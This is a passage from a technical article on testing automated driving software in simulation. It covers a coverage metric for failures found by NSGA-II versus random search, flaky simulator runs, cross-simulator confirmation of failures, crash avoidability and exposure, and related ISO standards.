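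The argument also applies only to the final front of a successful search. NSGA-II simulates many other scenarios before reaching that front, and a tester who archives them also has all the failures found along the way. It would take an experiment to determine whether the archived failures cover the failure region.

### Coverage Inverted Distance

To measure coverage, Sorokin and colleagues first need an approximation of the whole failure region. They use the grid of 15,625 valet parking scenarios and keep the points that fail. These form the reference set Z. If A is the set of failures that a search has found, its *Coverage Inverted Distance* (CID) is

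CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) Σ min ‖z − a‖, summed over all z in Z, with the minimum over a in A

This metric is the average distance from a failure in the reference set to the nearest failure the search found. Lower is better, and zero means the search found every failure in the set. The formula is the same as for inverted generational distance, but it measures distances between settings rather than between objective values.

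For the failure region on a line and a very fine reference set, CID is 0.25 for the search with failures at 0, 0, 1 and 1, and 0.08 for the search with evenly spread failures. CID therefore ranks the two searches correctly, unlike the average distance between pairs. Finding the same kind of failure repeatedly doesn't improve the score, because CID uses only the distance from each reference point to the nearest failure found.

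The formula doesn't rescale the variables. If the study used the raw values, missing some start times would count against a search far more than missing some walking speeds.

### The valet parking results

Each method had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations. The set A contains every failure from every generation, not just those in the final population. The three oracles define a large, a medium and a small failure region. OMOPSO is a particle swarm algorithm that, like NSGA-II, uses Pareto dominance.

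| Average CID (lower is better) | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.438 |
| NSGA-II with added diversity | 0.153 | 0.243 | 0.313 |
| OMOPSO | 0.106 | 0.326 | 0.451 |
| Random search | 0.073 | 0.171 | 0.272 |
| *Share of grid points that fail* | 3.6% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| *p-value, random search against NSGA-II* | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.0839 |
| *p-value, random search against added diversity* | 0.0019 | 0.083 | 0.4921 |

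Random search has the best average for every region, and its lead over plain NSGA-II is significant for the large and medium regions. The paper's introduction, however, states that the two methods perform equally on both the medium and small regions. The table of test results and the detailed discussion contradict this for the medium region, so the introduction is probably out of date or mistaken.

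Under the rank-sum test, the lead over plain NSGA-II would be significant for the small region too. The lead over the version with added diversity would fall just short of significance for the medium region, with a p-value of about 0.06.

The choice of reference set makes little difference. Sorokin and colleagues repeated the calculation with coarser grids and with points spaced as far apart as possible. Random search had the lowest average in all 15 combinations of reference set and oracle.

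The number of failures found is a poor measure of coverage, as the results for OMOPSO show. In the run that the paper plots for the large region, OMOPSO found only 57 failures while NSGA-II found 429, yet OMOPSO's average CID is less than half of NSGA-II's.

The result was even clearer for the study's other system, a classifier of handwritten digits, where random search was significantly better than all three other methods for every oracle. But between 18 and 27 per cent of the digits in the reference grids fail, so failures are easy to find at random, and driving software with a failure rate that high would hardly need a search method.

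### How far the result reaches

The absolute difference between the scores of NSGA-II and random search stays almost constant as the failure region gets smaller, at 0.158, 0.167 and 0.166. Sorokin and colleagues write that the difference shrinks, which is true in relative terms, since NSGA-II's score is 3.2 times as high as random search's for the large region and 1.6 times as high for the small one. The difference stops being significant because the runs vary more. The standard deviation rises from 0.004 to 0.140 for random search and from 0.055 to 0.225 for NSGA-II.

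The pattern also suggests that the thin front is not the main cause of NSGA-II's poor coverage. A stricter oracle keeps only the failures that are worst on the objectives, which generally lie nearer the front. If the only problem were that a curve cannot fill an area, NSGA-II should cover this narrower region better, but its score got worse. More likely, the population settles early in one part of the failure region and small mutation steps keep it there, with different runs settling in different parts. That would also explain the large variation between runs. If so, several short runs from different starting populations might cover more of the failure region than one long run, but the study didn't test this.

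The comparison would change if failures were much rarer. If they filled 0.01 per cent of the box, a fortieth of the size of the smallest failure region in the study, 2,000 random draws would have only an 18 per cent chance of finding even one. A search with good objectives might still find some, and a few failures from one corner would be better than none.

Coverage also depends on the number of variables. With three variables, 2,000 evenly spread points are spaced at about 8 per cent of each variable's range. With nine, as in the emergency-brake study by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, the spacing is about 43 per cent, so random search would also leave large gaps. It might still cover more than NSGA-II, but measuring this with a grid of 25 values per variable would take almost four trillion simulations. For problems with many variables, Sorokin and colleagues suggest using learned predictors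 or mathematical test functions with an added oracle. They present CID as a tool for people who develop search methods, not for everyday testing.

The experiments also allowed many evaluations. Random search needed up to 300 before it consistently covered more than plain NSGA-II. To overtake the version with added diversity, it needed 500 for the medium region and 1,500 for the small one. A tester who can run only 75 or 100 evaluations can't assume that random search will cover more.

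Wide coverage matters to a tester mainly because failures in different places may have different causes. Sorokin and colleagues did not investigate the causes of the valet parking failures. All of them involve the same pedestrian stepping out from behind the same obstacle, so NSGA-II's cluster of 429 failures might lead an engineer to the same faults as the 89 scattered ones.

### Methods that aim for coverage

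The version of NSGA-II with added diversity takes two ideas from DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella published in 2020. DeepJanus is also based on NSGA-II, but it searches for the boundary of the failure region. Each member of its population is a pair of very similar inputs, and the search looks for pairs in which the system handles one input correctly and fails on the other.

Sorokin and colleagues left out the pairs and the search for the boundary. They kept an extra objective, the distance from a scenario to an archive of earlier ones, and a *repopulation operator*, which replaces the most dominated scenarios in each generation with new random ones. A scenario enters the archive only if it is more than 0.29 from every scenario already there, which keeps out near-copies.

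For valet parking, these additions closed about 60 per cent of the gap between NSGA-II and random search on average. The improvement over plain NSGA-II is significant only for the large region, but there the number of failures fell from 429 to 137 in the plotted run. The repopulation operator also uses part of the budget for random search, so some of the improvement may come from drawing more scenarios at random.

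*Illumination search* divides the possible tests into cells instead of ranking them by dominance, and tries to find a good test for every cell. The cells are defined by features that people can interpret, such as the number of turns in a road and its sharpest bend. A scenario competes only with others in its own cell, so one very dangerous road can't push out all the rest. DeepHyperion (2021) applies this method to neural networks. The tester has to choose the features, though, and a failure that depends on something else, such as the car's speed, may still go unnoticed. In Feldt and Poulding's 2017 study of randomised and optimising methods, random testing covered such a map of features about as well as pure optimisation did.

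The classifier-based search by Sorokin and Kerscher already combines NSGA-II with random sampling. It finds more failures than random search when they are counted in objective space, but this count doesn't show how well the failures cover the search space. Sorokin and colleagues propose further work on combining random testing with machine learning.

A tester can also split the budget between random search and NSGA-II without any new algorithm. If 400 of the 2,000 valet parking evaluations are random draws, they have an 80 per cent chance of including a failure from the small region and will include about 14 from the large one. NSGA-II can then use the remaining 1,600 evaluations, starting from the most dangerous of the random scenarios in different parts of the box.

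## Whether a simulated failure is a real defect

A simulated crash may come from a fault in the driving software, but it may also come from the simulator, another road user's mistake or a situation that hardly ever occurs. The objective values can be the same in every case, so NSGA-II treats them alike.

Simulator faults are a particular problem because NSGA-II selects scenarios with extreme scores. Suppose each score is the true danger plus an independent simulator error, both normally distributed, and the true danger has twice the standard deviation of the error. The error averages zero over all scenarios, but among the top scorers it accounts on average for a fifth of the gap between their scores and the mean, because it contributes 1² to a total variance of 2² + 1². This share grows as the population converges and the scenarios become more alike, reaching four fifths when the true danger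 has only half the standard deviation of the error.

A severe simulator fault can score better than any real driving mistake. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) describes a case in CARLA in which the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. A search for large deviations from the lane would keep that scenario and breed new ones from it.

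### The same scenario, run ten times

A test is *flaky* if it passes in some runs and fails in others with no change to the test or the software. Amini and colleagues measured how often this happens in five set-ups. They ran 1,000 random scenarios per set-up (100 for TransFuser, the slowest), each ten times. They fixed the random seeds they could control and made both simulators advance in step with the test program. The table gives the share of scenarios with mixed verdicts for each of four requirements.

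| Driving software and simulator | Minutes per run | Stay in lane | Distance from vehicles | Distance from static objects | Reach destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's autopilot | 1.5 | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| Pylot in CARLA | 5.6 | 1% | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| TransFuser in CARLA | 12 | 40% | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| BeamNG's autopilot, small town | 2 | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG's autopilot, empty road | 1 | 1% | – | – | – |

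The last two rows use the same simulator and the same autopilot, so the difference must come from the scenarios. The town has a junction, other cars and static objects, while the other set-up is an empty single-lane road. Lane-keeping studies on empty roads are therefore likely to give more repeatable results than studies in traffic.

Pylot, which has separate modules for perception and control, was less flaky than TransFuser, which uses one neural network for everything. Amini and colleagues found that both systems gave identical outputs for identical inputs, so the variation had to come from outside the networks. They suspect small timing differences between the simulator and the driving software, and the random noise that both simulators add to camera images.

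Many failures disappear on a second run. When each of 1,000 Pylot scenarios ran once, 19 failed to keep a safe distance from other vehicles. Over ten runs, 66 failed at least once. In the flakiness table, 64 scenarios have mixed verdicts for this requirement, so if the scenarios are the same, only two failed every time. For CARLA's autopilot, the corresponding counts rise from 0 to 645, which flakiness can't explain because only 66 of 1,000 scenarios had mixed verdicts.

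Two members of the team also watched videos of 40 flaky scenarios. Only one, the case with the disappearing streets, broke the laws of physics. In 11, vehicle control became unstable, for example when the car began to spin. The other 28 showed ordinary driving with small differences, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and just missed it in others. Amini and colleagues conclude that testers should investigate such failures instead of discarding them.

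Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each with a newer version of TransFuser. The results varied in 96 of them, or 44 per cent. They count a scenario as flaky even if the verdict stays the same, for example when some runs have one collision and others have two. In one flaky scenario, a car in the next lane sometimes got ahead of the ego vehicle before cutting in, and the run ended in a severe crash. In other runs the car stayed behind, and the ego vehicle had a light crash and then completed its route.

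Almost all the CARLA runs began to differ within the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests that the cause is how the simulator sets up a scenario. The study used CARLA 0.9.15, which also has a known fault in its collision detection. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The driving software and the scenarios were different too, so the two rates aren't a direct comparison of the simulators, but they show that a tester has to measure flakiness for each set-up. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend a trial with at least 30 random scenarios and ten runs of each before the main experiment. At five minutes per run, the minimum of 300 runs takes 25 hours.

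### What noise does to selection

Suppose a search tries 1,000 near-miss scenarios that each have a 5 per cent chance of ending in a crash, and ten scenarios that always do. It will record about 60 crashes. If the tester reruns all 60 scenarios once, the ten that always crash will crash again, along with two or three of the other 50.

During the search, a scenario that usually ends in a near miss but crashed once by chance also keeps its score, and it can push out scenarios that are more dangerous on average. Running each scenario several times and averaging reduces the noise but uses up the budget. The following table is based on the earlier budget of 1,320 evaluations with a population of 40, and on a closest distance that varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 m.

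| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Full generations | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,320 | 33 | 0.10 m |
| 3 | 440 | 11 | 0.06 m |
| 5 | 264 | 6 | 0.04 m |
| 10 | 132 | 3 | 0.03 m |

Running every scenario ten times would leave hardly any simulation time for the search. It is usually better to run each scenario once during the search and rerun only the failures afterwards. A scenario that fails in ten out of ten reruns has a failure rate of at least 74 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If there are only five reruns and it fails them all, the lower bound is 55 per cent.

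The average can hide a real danger. A car that stops 2 m from a pedestrian in nine runs and hits her in the tenth has an average distance of 1.8 m, which looks safe. Amini and colleagues instead use the worst of the ten results, which exposes rare failures. Using the worst result as an objective also increases the influence of chance, because a scenario with a 5 per cent chance of a crash in each run has a 40 per cent chance of at least one crash in ten. The worst result is useful if the variation could also occur on a road, as small differences in timing could, but misleading if the variation comes from a simulator fault.

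Predicting which scenarios are flaky can reduce the number of reruns. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to judge from a single run whether a scenario's objective values would vary noticeably between runs. They repeated only the scenarios predicted to vary, and stopped repeating each one when it no longer looked flaky. For 1,000 Pylot scenarios, this took 3,631 simulations, compared with 10,000 for running every scenario ten times. The worst values found this way were more extreme than those from single runs, but less extreme than those from running every scenario ten times.

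Amini and colleagues also argue that flakiness affects the number of failures reported in earlier studies, but not the comparisons between testing methods. That would be true if chance failures raised every method's count equally, but they raise a genetic search's count more than random search's because a genetic search tests many near-copies of the same scenarios.

*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reruns failures without the simulator. It records the messages that pass between the modules of a driving system and uses them to replay the planning module alone. The replays reproduced the same 658 collision failures every time and took 44 to 78 per cent less time than repeating the full scenarios. Engineers can use them to debug a failure that recurs reliably, but can't tell from them whether the recorded inputs were realistic.

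### The same scenario in another simulator

A failure that recurs in every run may still depend on one simulator's model of brakes, cameras or pedestrians. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested this with the pedestrian-warning system from 2016. They ran NSGA-II 40 times in PreScan and 40 times in Pro-SiVIC, another commercial simulator, with the original settings and a very plain scene. Each set of runs ended with 400 scenarios, all collisions or near misses. A scenario counted as a safety violation if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian.

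By the usual measures, the two searches did equally well. Their hypervolumes did not differ significantly, and they found 229 and 236 violations. Then Borg and colleagues ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator:

| | Found in PreScan, rerun in Pro-SiVIC | Found in Pro-SiVIC, rerun in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in the original simulator | 229 | 236 |
| Violation again | 78 (34%) | 212 (90%) |
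| Still critical, but pedestrian detected | 45 | 0 |
| No longer a collision or near miss | 106 | 24 |

A tester with only PreScan would have reported 229 violations, two thirds of which disappear in Pro-SiVIC. The number of violations therefore depends as much on the choice of simulator as on the warning system. The violations that disappear could still be real defects, because the experiment had no road tests to show which simulator was closer to reality.

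The explanations for the failures differed too. Borg and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each set of results, and the two trees agreed on only one useful pattern, that the system does badly at high speed. Every scenario above 72 km/h in both sets was a violation. An engineer could act on that finding with more confidence than on a condition that appears in only one tree.

Some objectives carried over between simulators better than others. The distance between the pedestrian and the warning area differed by no more than about a metre in 87 per cent of the scenarios, whichever simulator they came from. The time to collision differed by more than 3.5 seconds in almost half of the scenarios transferred from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan. The system's sensor component calculates this time, and it returns 4 seconds both when the pedestrian is far away and when the sensor fails to detect her. A small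 difference between two sensor models can therefore change the objective from near zero to its maximum. Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators, and measures that depend less on a simulator's internal workings.

### Searching in two simulators at once

The *digital siblings* method runs a separate search in each of two simulators, transfers the tests between them and reports a failure only if it occurs in both. According to *Two is better than one* (2024), the pair predicted the failures of a digital twin (a simulation of a particular physical system) better than either simulator alone. But each search still spends much of its time on failures that the other simulator does not reproduce.

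*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* moves the comparison into the search itself. Its method, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators and ranks the results by dominance on four objectives:

- the car's largest distance from the lane centre in one simulator
- the same distance in the other simulator
- the difference between the two distances (to be minimised)
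- the difference from earlier roads (to be maximised)

The third objective favours roads on which the simulators agree. On its own, it would also favour roads on which the car drives perfectly in both, so the search combines it with the first two objectives. At the end of the search, only roads that make the car leave its lane in both simulators count as failures.

The experiment used three lane-keeping neural networks and three simulators: BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. To check a failure, Sorokin and his co-authors ran it five times in each simulator not used in the search, and confirmed it only if the car failed every time. On average, they confirmed 70 per cent of the failures from MultiSim, 65 per cent from digital siblings and 47 per cent from searches in one simulator.

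Part of that lead follows from the design. MultiSim's failures have already occurred in two simulators before the check begins, while those from an ordinary search have occurred in only one and must then recur in two others. The number of confirmed failures is a fairer measure, and by that measure the results are mixed. On the DAVE-2 network, a search in Udacity alone found about as many confirmed failures as the best pair of simulators, because it found more failures before the check. On TCP, a network that also uses a planned path, two of the three pairs found more confirmed failures than any single simulator.

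The choice of simulator pair also greatly affects the share of failures confirmed. With BeamNG and Donkey, the share was 99 per cent for DAVE-2 but only 25 per cent for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, it was 55 per cent for DAVE-2 and 80 per cent for TCP. A tester can't know the best pair in advance. Udacity and Donkey also share a game engine and a simple type of physics, so a failure in both is weaker evidence than a failure in two simulators with less in common.

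Each evaluation requires two simulations, so if the simulators are equally fast and run one after the other, the search covers about half as many roads in the same time. On DAVE-2, MultiSim needed 35 to 56 per cent of its time budget to find its first confirmed failure, compared with 22 to 26 per cent for a single simulator. On TCP, MultiSim was faster on average, needing 31 to 41 per cent compared with 59 to 80 per cent for a single simulator, though with six runs per method, few of these differences were significant. Using a classifier to predict where two simulators will disagree, so that the search can skip those roads, raised the median number of confirmed failures.

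Agreement among the three simulators doesn't prove that the car would fail on a road, because all three could omit the same property of real tyres or light.

### Crashes that the software could not prevent

If a pedestrian steps out directly in front of a moving car, no driving software can stop the car in time. Suppose the car in the valet parking scenario is moving at 3 m/s, reacts after half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². It travels 1.5 m before braking and 3² / (2 × 8) = 0.56 m while braking, about 2.1 m in all. If the pedestrian appears 1.5 m ahead and stays in the car's path, it will hit her.

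Whether that crash was avoidable depends on the moment from which the tester judges it. Once the pedestrian is visible, it is too late to avoid the crash. But a car approaching the obstacle at 1 m/s would have needed less than 0.6 m to stop, and a cautious human driver might well have slowed down. A tester who considered only stopping distance would excuse software that drives too fast past places where people may be hidden.

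Calò, Arcaini and colleagues proposed a different test in 2020. They treat a collision as avoidable if the same driving software would have prevented it with different settings. After one search finds a collision, a second can look for such settings. Luo and colleagues did something similar by hand when they adjusted Mazda's planner.

This test can help identify a repair, but it can mislead in both directions. Settings that make the car crawl would avoid nearly every crash, so the tester must also require the car to reach its destination in a reasonable time. If the detector never recognises pedestrians in fog, the car may hit them whatever the planner's settings. The tester would then classify the crash as unavoidable, although a better detector would have prevented it.

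A crash may also be another driver's fault. In the two-stage search by Chen and colleagues, the other cars follow preset speeds and manoeuvres whatever the ego vehicle does, so one could hit it from behind while it waits. Their program therefore saves a collision for analysis only if the ego vehicle caused it. Such a filter keeps other collisions out of the final count, but the search may still use evaluations on them. Changing the objective, as Nejati and colleagues did for pedestrians who walk into the side of the car, avoids much of that waste.

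Whether a collision counts as a defect also depends on what the system is supposed to do. The pedestrian-warning system detected the pedestrian in 171 of the 400 PreScan scenarios, and the simulator recorded a collision in all 171. Because the system never brakes, a collision after a detection doesn't by itself show a defect. A warning that comes too late could still be one, and Borg and colleagues point out that a tester needs to know whether a driver would have had enough time to react between detection and impact.

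### How likely the scenario is

A tester cannot estimate how often the car will have an accident from the number of failures a search finds. The estimate requires the *exposure*, which is how often each situation occurs in real traffic. If p(x) is the probability that a drive contains scenario x, and the software fails in x with probability r(x), the failure rate per drive is the sum of p(x) × r(x) over all scenarios. NSGA-II finds scenarios with a high r(x) but provides no information about p(x).

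Suppose the parking software hits every pedestrian who walks faster than 1.8 m/s. These speeds make up 13 per cent of the permitted range, so the software fails in about 13 per cent of random scenarios, and it might fail in half of the scenarios that a guided search evaluates. In real car parks, perhaps one parking manoeuvre in 1,000 involves a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle, and 2 per cent of those people walk that fast. The car would then hit somebody once in 50,000 manoeuvres, however many failures the search reports.

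If 10,000 cars with this software each parked twice a day, they would hit a pedestrian every two or three days. A rare scenario can therefore still justify a repair, and a tester shouldn't discard a failure just because it looks unusual. However, the pedestrian-warning study allowed pedestrians to move at up to 18 km/h, a fast run, and an engineer might reasonably give failures involving running pedestrians lower priority than failures at walking pace.

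A tester can estimate a failure rate from random samples by drawing them from a realistic distribution, or by drawing them from another known distribution and reweighting them. Scenarios from NSGA-II can't be used this way directly, because each generation depends on the results of the one before and nobody knows the probability that the search would try a given scenario. The tester can instead use the search to find a failure region, then estimate from traffic data how often drives enter it. The estimate will be too low if the search has missed other failure regions.

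### What the ISO standards cover

ISO 34505:2025 covers evaluating test scenarios for automated driving and generating test cases from them. According to the Chinese car site Sina Auto (新浪汽车's *我国牵头制定！这一自动驾驶新国际标准正式发布* (2026)), it sets requirements for determining a scenario's exposure, complexity and criticality, and defines a general method for generating test cases and the features they need to have. The objectives in an NSGA-II search measure only criticality, so a tester who wants to evaluate the resulting scenarios by all three has to assess exposure and complexity separately.

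Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported the publication of ISO/PAS 34506:2026 on 5 November 2026 and described it as the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. The standard covers how well the simulation performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. It can support the evidence that manufacturers submit under UN Regulation No. 185, which requires a combination of virtual, track and real-world tests and proof that the test environments are credible. It does not replace the regulation's requirements.

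In search-based testing, the conditions under which a simulator has been tested against reality matter as much as its general accuracy. NSGA-II tends to end up at the edges of the parameter ranges, where cars are fastest and pedestrians step out latest. A simulator that reproduces ordinary braking accurately may be wrong about an emergency stop on a tight bend, so a team relying on such scenarios needs track measurements from similar conditions.
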